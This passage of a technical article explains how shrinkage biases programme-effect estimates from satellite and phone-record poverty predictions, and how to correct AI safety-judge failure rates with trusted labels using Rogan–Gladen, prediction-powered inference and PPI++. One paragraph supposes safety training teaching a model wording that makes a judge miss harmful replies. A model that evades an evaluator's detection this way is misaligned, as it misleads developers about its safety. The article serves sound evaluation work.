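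### Why accurate predictions understate an effect

Developers usually train a model to minimize its squared error, which pulls its predictions toward the average. In their paper on debiasing, Pettersson and colleagues give the example of a place whose image suggests a wealth index of 80. If the training data contains one such place and thousands with an index of about 70, the model will predict something closer to 70. For the same reason, its predictions for very poor places are too high.

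As before, let $Y$ be a village's true wealth and $S$ the prediction, and suppose that

$$S = kY + m + e$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1, $m$ is a constant, and $e$ is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to wealth and to the programme. If a government chooses the villages for a programme at random, the constant cancels and the noise averages out, which leaves

$$\bar S_{\text{treated}} - \bar S_{\text{control}} = k\,(\bar Y_{\text{treated}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}})$$

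With $k = 0.7$, a programme that raises wealth by 5 index points appears to raise it by 3.5. A larger trial makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

R-squared gives a rough idea of $k$. An ideal error-minimizing model predicts the average wealth of all villages whose images look alike. True wealth is then the prediction plus unrelated noise, which is Berkson error. It follows that $\operatorname{cov}(S,Y) = \operatorname{var}(S)$, so

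$$k = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(S,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(S)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)} = R^2$$

A map with an R-squared of 0.75 should therefore understate effects by about a quarter. Pettersson and colleagues' models had an R-squared of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average $k$ of 0.79. Analysts can easily miss this shrinkage if they check a map by regressing the survey on the predictions, because an ideal model gives a slope of 1 in that regression however small $k$ is.

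### Undoing the shrinkage

The simplest remedy is *linear calibration*. The map-makers set aside some labelled villages during training, regress the predictions for those villages on the labels to estimate $k$ and $m$, and replace every prediction with $(S-m)/k$. In the example, the apparent gain of 3.5 points becomes 3.5/0.7, or 5. The method needs no labels from the trial, so one team can calibrate a map once for many later studies. But it assumes that predictions and labels have a straight-line relationship and that $k$ is the same in the trial as in the villages set aside.

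Noise in the labels makes this correction too strong. If the labels contain classical error, the regression estimates $k$ times the labels' reliability. In the earlier example with 25 households per village, reliability was 0.98, so the bias hardly matters. With three households it was 0.84, so the analyst would estimate $k$ as 0.59 instead of 0.7 and correct the apparent 3.5 points to 6 instead of 5. An analyst who knows the reliability can divide the estimate by it to recover $k$.

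Linear calibration stretches all predictions by the same factor. *Tweedie's correction*, which Pettersson and colleagues adapt from a statistical formula of the 1950s, lets the stretch depend on how common each level of wealth is. Because the model's predictions lean toward common levels, the correction moves them the other way:

$$\tilde S = S - \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dS}\log p(S)$$

Here $p(S)$ is the density of predictions at $S$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's errors. Among the richest villages the density falls as $S$ rises, so the derivative is negative and the correction raises the prediction. If the predictions follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.75 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the correction multiplies every prediction's distance from the average by 1.33, as does dividing by a $k$ of 0.75. The two methods give different results when the distribution is lopsided or has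 several peaks.

Anyone using Tweedie's correction should be careful, because the formula that Pettersson and colleagues print seems to differ from the one they used in their experiments. The printed formula has a plus sign, a separate density for each treatment group and a final division by $k$. Its density term averages zero within each group, so only the division by $k$ can correct an average effect. But the experiments set $k$ to 1, which makes the division change nothing. The corrections in those experiments lowered the predictions for regions that the model had overrated, so they seem to come from a version with a minus sign.

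Another approach is to change how the model is trained. Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, estimated that access to the electricity grid raised village asset wealth in rural Uganda by 0.17 standard deviations. In the version published in 2022, the team divides villages into fifths by wealth, calculates the average error in each fifth, and adds a penalty to the training loss based on the largest of these errors. The penalty discourages overestimates of wealth in the poorest villages and underestimates in the richest. This method requires retraining the model, so a researcher who has only the finished map cannot use it.

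Researchers can also collect fresh labels in the trial itself and use them to correct the predictions, as in prediction-powered inference.

### How the corrections performed

Pettersson and colleagues first compared the remedies in a simulation, where they knew the true effects. They varied the effect from −2 to 2, estimated it with each method, and regressed the estimates on the true values, where a slope of 1 means no shrinkage.

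| Remedy | What it needs | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Changed training loss | Retraining the model | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Fresh labels | Survey data for 10 percent of the trial | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | Labels set aside during map-making | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | Error variance and density from the map-makers' data | 1.00 | 0.04 |

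The model's R-squared was about 0.5, so the uncorrected slope is close to what the rule of thumb predicts. Conditions were nearly ideal for the corrections that need no new labels. The simulated images depended only on wealth, so the programme could affect them only by changing wealth, and the training and test data came from the same process.

On real survey data from Africa, the changed loss raised $k$ from 0.79 to 0.99. But R-squared fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, so a researcher who chose between the two maps by R-squared would pick the one that understates effects more. Tweedie's correction also improved estimates of districts' average wealth, raising the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cutting the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 index points. In districts with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the slope was 0.99.

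Pettersson and colleagues then looked at aid projects funded by China and the World Bank. For each funder and sector, they compared villages in districts that had a project with villages elsewhere, once using the survey and once using predictions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the survey, the uncorrected predictions scored 0.958, a correction using fresh labels for 10 percent of villages scored 0.981, and Tweedie's correction scored 0.998. With enough fresh labels, the fresh-label correction scored higher than Tweedie's.

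In districts with Chinese health projects, surveyed villages were 19.7 points richer than villages elsewhere, on an index from 0 to 100. The gap in the uncorrected predictions was 19.4 points. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Health projects are very unlikely to raise wealth by that much in a few years, so most of the gap probably existed before the projects began. The comparison shows that the map reproduces differences between places, but a programme evaluation depends on whether it also detects changes within them.

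### Measurement stability

A researcher who applies a model to a trial assumes that something about the link between images and poverty carries over from the labelled villages. Rambachan and colleagues ask what that should be. Wealth changes the image, since a family with more money may buy a better roof, but the image doesn't change wealth. They therefore assume that villages with the same outcome and the same programme status look alike in both samples, which they call *measurement stability*. With $X$ for the remote signal and $D$ for whether a village received the programme,

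$$f(X \mid Y, D, \text{labelled sample}) = f(X \mid Y, D, \text{trial})$$

The poverty rate and the programme's effect may differ between the samples. The assumption is plausible if the same satellite photographs both samples in the same season. It may fail if the labelled images show green fields after the rains and the trial images show bare ground.

Suppose the signal is the share of homes with metal roofs. In the labelled sample the average share is 30 percent in poor villages and 70 percent in the others. In the trial, it ends up 4 points higher in treated villages than in control villages. For a yes/no outcome, Rambachan and colleagues' method divides one difference by the other:

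$$\text{effect on poverty} = \frac{\bar X_{\text{treated}} - \bar X_{\text{control}}}{\bar X_{\text{poor}} - \bar X_{\text{not poor}}} = \frac{4}{30-70} = -0.10$$

The programme cut the share of poor villages by 10 percentage points. This effect can be estimated from any summary of the image whose average differs between poor and other villages. The estimate is the programme's effect on the summary divided by that difference. If the summary is a yes/no classification of villages as poor, the denominator is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

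The usual procedure reuses the reverse relationship, the probability that a village with a given image is poor. That probability depends on how common poverty is, which a successful programme changes. For example, suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of poor villages and 10 percent of others, and half the villages in its training data are poor. A flagged village in that data has a 90 percent chance of being poor, and an unflagged one has a 10 percent chance. If a programme then cuts poverty by 10 percentage points, the share of flagged villages falls by 8 points, and average predicted poverty falls by $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$ points.

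Rambachan and colleagues prove that, with a yes/no outcome, the usual procedure always shrinks the effect in this way unless the signal predicts the outcome perfectly. When the shrinkage varies between regions, the estimated average effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose a programme cuts poverty by 10 points in forest villages and raises it by 4 points in farmland villages, and the procedure keeps 20 percent of the effect in forest and 90 percent in farmland. With equal numbers of each, poverty falls by 3 points on average, but the procedure estimates a rise of 0.8 points.

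They tested their method on a randomized trial of biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Data on village poverty were available for all 291 subdistricts, but they ignored the data for 155 and used night-time brightness and satellite images instead, along with poverty data from the other 136 subdistricts and from villages outside the study. For three measures of poverty, the estimated effects had the same sign as those from the full data and were similar in size. In a second trial, which paid farmers in Punjab not to burn crop residue, the usual procedure estimated an effect 47 percent smaller than their method did. Nobody had measured burning directly in that trial, so they could not check which estimate was closer to the true effect.

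Suppose a programme pays for metal roofs, raising the share of homes that have them by 20 points but leaving everyone's consumption unchanged. The same formula gives 20/(−40), a 50-point fall in poverty, although nobody is less poor. The estimate is wrong because families in the labelled villages bought their own roofs, so a metal roof was a sign of money there, whereas the programme paid for the extra roofs in the treated villages.

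Rambachan and colleagues handle such cases with labelled data from villages that have already received the programme, which show what poor villages with subsidized roofs look like. Without such data, they must also assume *no direct effect*, meaning that the programme changes the signal only by changing the outcome. Linear calibration needs this assumption too, because it requires the noise $e$ to be unrelated to the programme. An analyst can partly test it by comparing estimates from different summaries of the image. If the estimate based on roofs is a 50-point fall in poverty and the estimate based on night-time brightness is no change, at least one is misleading. In the Indian trial, treated and untreated villages with the same poverty status looked alike on two of the three poverty measures, and differed by a marginally significant amount on the third.

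### A cash-transfer trial in Togo

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) compares effect estimates from surveys with estimates from phone records in a randomized trial of cash transfers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly paid poor people in rural areas $13 to $15.50 a month for five months. To qualify, people had to be on the electoral roll in one of the 100 poorest cantons, and their phone records had to suggest that they lived on less than $1.25 a day. The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 people to receive the money as soon as they registered, between November 2020 and January 2021, and another 21,410 to receive it from June 2021. The second group was not told in advance that the money was coming. In May 2021 interviewers phoned a sample from both groups and obtained 9,511 usable interviews.

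For the phone-based estimates, the researchers summarized each person's calls, contacts, movements and data use in 824 measures. They trained one set of models on a survey from before the payments and another on the May 2021 survey, then predicted outcomes for almost everyone in the trial. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Survey | Phone model trained before payments | Phone model trained after payments |
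|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | No data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All seven outcomes | 0.061 | No data | 0.015 |

An evaluator with only the phone records would have concluded that the money did little or nothing. The estimates for mental health and access to health care were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the survey did not find the gain in access to health care. With this many outcomes, chance alone could easily produce one or two such results.

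Shrinkage can explain the missing effect on food security. The later models explained only 0.8 percent of its variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 between prediction and survey. Even if the predictions are rescaled to have the same spread as the survey answers, an effect of 0.064 should appear as about 0.006, less than half the standard error of 0.013. Calibrating the estimate by dividing it by 0.09 would restore the expected size of the effect, but the effect would still be too small to detect because the standard error would also rise, to about 0.15, more than twice the effect.

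Phone records had worked well for choosing recipients in Togo, but their predictions were weak in the trial, partly because everyone in it was poor. That left little variation to predict, just as reliability falls when a population becomes more alike. Low variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models did better on an asset-based poverty score, with an R-squared of 0.14 before the payments and 0.05 after. Aiken and colleagues point out that this score varies much more between cantons than food security does, and phone records show where people live. The relationship between phone use and poverty also changed over time. On the May 2021 data, the poverty model trained nine months earlier had an R-squared of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a newly trained one.

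Aiken and colleagues doubt that noisy survey answers were the main problem, partly because the survey was precise enough to detect the programme's effects. This is weak evidence, because noise in an outcome lowers R-squared even when it averages out over thousands of people. More convincingly, they trained a model to predict who had received the money, a label with almost no error, and it did barely better than guessing. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, the payments changed phone use only slightly. The number of active days, for example, rose by 0.064 standard deviations.

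Mobile-money records are a real counterpart to the metal roofs in this trial. The government paid people through mobile-money accounts, so Aiken and colleagues left these records out of their main analysis. When they added them, the model could distinguish recipients from non-recipients almost perfectly. In earlier work, mobile-money use had been an important predictor of wealth, so a model that relied on it could have predicted an improvement in people's lives just because they had received the payment.

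The published version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), reports that combining the predictions with outcome data collected after the payments gave effects similar to the survey's. But collecting these new labels required the kind of survey that phone records were supposed to replace.

### Differences between places and changes over time

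Satellite maps have a similar weakness, because they predict changes in wealth poorly. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos (2024), in *Limitations of Non-Traditional Data*, used surveys that returned to the same households in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda between 2007 and 2021. They split each survey cluster's wealth into its average over all years and its yearly departures from that average, then trained separate models for each. With satellite data and OpenStreetMap, a public map made by volunteers, the best model of average asset wealth reached an R-squared of 0.52, while no model of changes over time reached 0.04. For consumption, the figures were 0.46 for averages and less than 0.01 for changes.

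A single score can hide this problem. Asset wealth varied at least four times as much between clusters as within a cluster over time. The two models combined had an overall R-squared of 0.49, almost all of it from telling rich places from poor ones.

Some of the failure may come from the labels, since the surveys averaged only about eight households per cluster and yearly changes are small. Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos found that removing the clusters with the fewest households didn't help much. Requiring at least three years between visits raised the R-squared for changes in asset wealth to only 0.07. Their images had a resolution of 30 metres, and they suggest that counting vehicles or types of roof in sharper images might work better.

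This result undermines the simplest use of linear calibration. Map-makers estimate $k$ by comparing villages, whereas a programme changes the same village over time. A model may have learned that villages near a paved road are rich. If a cash programme makes a remote village richer, the road is still far away, so the prediction may hardly change. If $k$ is 0.8 across villages but 0.1 for changes over time, a true gain of 5 points appears as a predicted gain of 0.5, and dividing by 0.8 raises it only to about 0.6.

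Predictions can still work when a programme is large and changes something visible. Aiken and colleagues cite a study by Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro of one-off $1,000 transfers in rural Kenya, in which satellite estimates of housing quality gave effects similar to the survey's, though noisier. They also note that Ratledge and colleagues' estimates for Uganda were in a similar range to those from household surveys alone. But predictions are safe to use only in a narrow range of cases. Electrification, for example, could bias the estimates, because new street lights would make a village brighter at night even if nobody there had become richer.

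### Judge scores before and after safety training

AI developers face the same problem when they use a judge to test whether safety training worked. They need the judge to flag the same share of harmful replies after training as before, and the same share of acceptable ones. But training may change a model's style as well as its behaviour. The model may learn to add warnings and apologies, for example, which make the judge more likely to rate a reply as safe. Suppose 20 percent of replies are harmful both before and after training. The judge flags 5 percent of acceptable replies both times, but the share of harmful replies it catches falls from 90 to 60 percent because of the new wording. The share of all replies flagged then falls from 22 to 16 percent, although the model is no safer. Dividing this apparent gain by the judge's original Youden's J of 0.85 would increase it from 6 points to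 7. To find the mistake, the developers would need trusted labels for replies from both versions of the model.

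## Correcting a failure rate with a small set of trusted labels

If people label a few hundred replies that the judge has also labelled, testers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the failure rate for the whole test. The two main ways of doing this date from the 1970s. The one from epidemiology divides by the judge's Youden's J, and the one from survey sampling adds the judge's average error back to its score.

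### Dividing by Youden's J

As before, let $\pi$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of all replies that the judge flags is

$$p = t\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + J\pi$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\pi = \frac{p-f}{J}$$

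If a judge catches 80 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable ones, J is 0.7. When it flags 24 percent of a model's replies, the true failure rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.7, or 20 percent. If safety training then cuts the true rate to 10 percent, the judge flags 17 percent, so the flagged rate falls by only 7 points when the true rate falls by 10.

A raw score can be too high or too low, depending on the true failure rate. When 20 percent of the replies are harmful, this judge's false alarms add 8 points and its misses remove 4, so the score is 4 points too high. When 60 percent are harmful, false alarms add 4 points and misses remove 12, so the score is 8 points too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when a third of the replies are harmful.

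Economists use the same equation for misclassified outcomes. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) put it inside a regression, replacing $\pi$ with a probability that depends on each person's characteristics. They had no trusted labels, so they estimated the error rates within the regression, whereas AI testers can usually measure them directly.

### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's average and adds the average gap between trusted labels and the judge's verdicts. With $G$ for the judge's verdict and $T$ for the trusted label, both 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable, the estimate is

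$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(T_j - G_j)$$

The first average covers the $N$ replies that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers the $n$ replies in the validation sample. If the validation sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

Survey statisticians have used this formula for half a century. If they have a predicted income for every household in a census and true incomes for a few hundred, they can estimate the average income by taking the average prediction and adding the average error (true income minus predicted income) among those few hundred. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described this *difference estimator* in 1976. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical and argues that machine-learning researchers have not fully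 acknowledged this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the newer name, does mention that its estimator for an average is the difference estimator. The paper also extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression slopes, and its method works with predictions from any model.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda = \bar T + \lambda\,(\bar G_{\text{large set}} - \bar G_{\text{validation}})$$

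Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the average of the trusted labels. The best $\lambda$ is close to the slope from regressing trusted labels on verdicts, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. Mozer points out that survey statisticians also know this version, which they call the generalized regression estimator.

To compare the methods, suppose a tester has 10,500 replies, of which 20 percent are actually harmful, and uses the judge from the earlier example. People label 500 replies drawn at random and find that 90, or 18 percent, are harmful. The judge flagged 72 of those 90 and 41 of the other 410, so it flagged 22.6 percent of the sample. It flags 24 percent of the remaining 10,000 replies. Prediction-powered inference estimates the harmful rate at 24 + (18 − 22.6), or 19.4 percent.

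| Method | Estimate in this example (%) | Typical error with 500 labels (points) | Typical error with 100 labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 24.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trusted labels alone | 18.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20.0 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 19.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 18.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Rogan–Gladen is correct in this example only because the sample happened to reproduce the judge's error rates exactly. Over many samples, it has the largest typical (root-mean-square) error of the three corrections, and its error is also larger than that of the trusted labels alone. This is because it uses the validation sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of that random sample that was harmful, 18 percent, which is itself good evidence about the failure rate.

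### Precision and assumptions

This ranking holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for yes/no labels. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the failure rate and both error rates together to fit all the data, does equally well. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a constrained form of maximum likelihood and can let the judge's error rates differ between kinds of reply.

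Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan–Gladen can stay accurate when the failure rate changes. Suppose the tester keeps her old validation sample after safety training cuts the true failure rate from 20 to 10 percent. The judge now flags 17 percent. Prediction-powered inference still subtracts the old average error of 4 points and gives 13 percent, but Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In the paper's simulations, it stayed unbiased when the validation sample had a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test, while prediction-powered inference did not.

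That advantage requires $t$ and $f$ to stay the same, which is the yes/no version of the measurement stability that Rambachan and colleagues assume for satellite images. If the judge had the same $t$ and $f$ for every model's replies, testers could also save money on labelling by reusing one validation sample for several models. A tester who can afford to label a fresh random sample doesn't need this assumption and gets a more precise estimate from PPI++.

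### When correcting makes the score worse

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. If the flagged share is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and by 5 points when J is 0.2. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². The full formula, with $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ acceptable replies in the validation sample, is

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

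Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many replies people have labelled.

With 100 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be closer to the true rate than the raw score in more than half of the samples the tester might draw, but its misses would be larger, so its typical error is 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the raw score. Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner which found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. The raw score is most accurate near the failure rate at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel. At a true rate of 30 percent, it would be only one point too high. But the tester needs trusted labels to know whether the mistakes cancel, so this is a poor reason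 to skip the validation sample.

Lee and colleagues derive how large the validation sample must be before the correction reduces bias. For a judge that is right 60 percent of the time on both kinds of reply, their formula gives a minimum of about 30 labels. With that few labels, the standard error would be about 45 percentage points, far too large for a useful estimate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with equally weak judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

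Fiedler recommends reporting J with its own interval before trusting any corrected score. When the AI model Mistral Large marked another model's answers to biology questions, J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the judge may do no better than chance, and dividing by such a J could produce almost any failure rate.

Even a fairly good judge may add less precision than its users expect. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, treating a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as trusted labels and using two AI judges for the rest. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with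 prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The usual formula applied to the trusted votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven judges on Chatbot Arena. For every judge, averaging the human labels would have been more precise than using the same labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction. If half the replies are failures, the correction is more precise only when the judge is right more than 85 percent of the time on both failures and successes, even with unlimited judged replies. If a tenth are failures, the judge must be right about 93 percent of the time. Judges can meet this condition on easier tasks, as GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

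PPI++ has a lower bar, and testers can estimate its benefit in advance. If $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and trusted labels, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of replies, then $n$ labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

labels without a judge. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.43, which makes 500 labels worth about 850. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to set rules of thumb. A judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and below 0.2 testers should discard its verdicts and analyse the human labels alone. Like reliability, $\rho^2$ depends on the population. For the same judge it drops to 0.31 when the failure rate is 10 percent.

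### Drawing and labelling the validation sample

Testers should finish adjusting the judge before they draw the validation sample. If they rewrite its instructions to fix its mistakes on the labelled replies, it will make fewer mistakes on those replies than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking, and includes even informal tweaks made after glancing at a few disagreements. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) describes the same problem in surveys when statisticians fit a prediction model to the households they later use to correct it. Testers with too few labels for two separate sets can split them into parts, adjust the judge on all but one part, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat with each part left out in turn.

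Evaluators should draw the replies for trusted labeling at random from the test itself. Choosing replies that look interesting, or that were hard for the judge to score, breaks the guarantee behind both corrections. If the test repeats each request many times, evaluators should sample requests rather than single replies, because replies to the same request tend to be similar, a problem survey statisticians call clustering. Fifty replies to each of ten requests provide much less information than one reply to each of 500.

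A random sample can give some replies a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the tester knows the chances and weights the labels accordingly. Suppose she labels 250 flagged and 250 unflagged replies, and finds that about two-thirds of the flagged ones and 5 percent of the unflagged ones are harmful. Weighting each group by its share of the whole test gives 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053, or 20 percent, which is the correct failure rate. Without weights, the judge's true-positive rate would seem to be 93 percent and its false-positive rate 26 percent, and Rogan–Gladen would give an impossible failure rate of −3 percent. Unweighted prediction-powered inference would give 10 percent.

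With the right weights, sampling groups at different rates can reduce the number of labels needed. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule assigns more labels to groups where the errors vary more. Here it would take about 40 percent of the sample from the flagged replies, although they make up 24 percent of the total. The estimate's typical error would fall from 1.4 points to 1.3, a small gain for this judge.

The people who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. Someone who knows that the judge has passed a reply may read it less carefully and pass it too, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Hiding which version of the model wrote each reply helps for the same reason. The tester should also use one fixed version of the judge for all the replies. Mozer warns that companies often update their models without notice, so the verdicts on the validation sample and on the remaining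 replies might come from different versions of the judge.

Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and his software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the statistical methods to work properly, and most safety tests will need more. With 30 labels, the PPI++ estimate in the running example would typically differ from the true rate by about 5.5 percentage points, and the judge's true-positive rate would be estimated from about six harmful replies.

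The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo simulated studies that used a judge to compare equally good systems. Uncorrected tests could still show a false difference about 37 percent of the time when *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. For numerical scores, the risk was often highest where agreement was high. If a judge ranks replies consistently but slightly favors one system, there is little random noise to mask the bias, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

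### An interval with both sources of error

The uncertainty in a corrected failure rate comes from both the judged replies and the validation sample. Leaving out the validation sample's share makes the result look much more precise than it is. If the tester in the example treated the error rates of 0.8 and 0.1 as exact, she would report a 95 percent margin of 1.2 points either side of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Including the uncertainty in those rates widens the margin to 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while intervals that accounted for both sources of uncertainty contained it about 95 percent of the time.

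The variance formula gives such an interval for Rogan–Gladen. The *bootstrap* is a more general method. A computer draws a new set of judged replies and a new validation sample, with replacement, from the tester's existing ones, then recalculates the entire correction. It repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If each request produced many replies, the computer should redraw whole requests. The bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when samples are very small, and Arawjo recommends other methods for such samples.

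If the judge and the raters agree on all 30 labelled replies, both the formula and the bootstrap estimate the judge's error rate as zero, although it could be as high as one in ten. To allow for this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary replies to the sample, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes. Lee and colleagues build a similar adjustment into their interval.

Testers also need to decide whether the interval should describe only the replies already collected or how the model would behave on further requests of the same kind. For the collected replies, they can treat the population as a fixed list, as survey statisticians usually do, so the average prediction over the whole list has no sampling error. An interval for further requests also has to account for chance in which requests the test included.

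Published figures for the number of labels needed can mislead. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example the corrected accuracy is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. With the same judge and an accuracy of 50 percent, 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

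Both corrections move the judge's score toward what the human raters would have found if they had labelled every reply, so any mistakes the raters make carry over into the corrected score. Suppose raters catch 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly mark 5 percent of acceptable ones as harmful. If the true failure rate is 20 percent, they would find 0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 80, or 22 percent. As the raters label more replies, both methods converge on 22 percent and the tester becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

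Rater errors also make the judge look worse. In this example, if the raters and the judge make their mistakes independently, the judge's apparent J falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Rogan–Gladen is also no longer robust to changes in the failure rate, because the judge's apparent error rates now depend on how common failures are. If the true rate falls to 10 percent and the tester reuses the old validation sample, the corrected rate is 9.4 percent, whereas the raters would find 13.5 percent.

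A tester who knows the raters' error rates can apply Rogan–Gladen a second time. Subtracting the raters' 5 percent false-positive rate from the 22 percent estimate and dividing by their J of 0.85 recovers the 20 percent rate. To learn the raters' error rates, she could ask experts to spend much longer labeling a random part of the validation sample. Having two or three ordinary raters label each reply is cheaper, but it works only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

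### When raters reasonably disagree

Some replies have no single correct label. A general explanation of how locks work might count as help with burglary under one reading of a written standard and as ordinary education under another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a rater finds more than one label reasonable but the instructions allow only one choice. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial AI models, judges chosen for their agreement with these forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by the researchers' method, which asks raters to mark every label they consider reasonable.

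When raters must label every reply "harmful" or "acceptable", the failure rate can change even if the replies don't. Suppose 10 percent of replies are clearly harmful, 70 percent are clearly acceptable, and raters find either label reasonable for the remaining 20 percent. If raters choose "harmful" for a quarter of the unclear replies, the failure rate is 15 percent. If they choose it for three-quarters, the rate is 25 percent. Either correction would adjust the judge's score to match the rate that the raters' choices produced.

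An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argues that this casts doubt on the reliability of prediction-powered inference. The criticism applies more to the labels than to the formula, which still recovers the average rating it is meant to estimate. In the paper's simulations, making raters pick a single label gave lower rates of toxic language than counting the replies that enough raters thought could reasonably be called toxic. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since a rater who picks "toxic" must also consider that label reasonable. Rater mistakes had a modest effect on which judge came out best but a significant effect on estimated failure rates, so a validation sample good enough for choosing a judge may not be good enough for correcting the failure rate it reports.

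Testers can reduce the problem by adding a "both are reasonable" option and deciding in advance how to count it. In the same simulations, one rating per reply with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice ratings per reply. For a high-risk subject like weapons, a developer might count every unclear reply as a failure, which makes the failure rate in the example 30 percent. Counting only the clear failures makes it 10 percent.

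Testers must also choose between the average rating and the majority verdict. If 40 percent of raters would call each reply harmful, the average rating is 40 percent, but no reply is harmful by majority vote. One randomly chosen rater per reply is enough to estimate the average rating but not the majority verdict, because a single rater often disagrees with the majority. In the simulations, decisions based on one rating differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30 percent of items.

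## Comparing AI models when the judge errs differently on each

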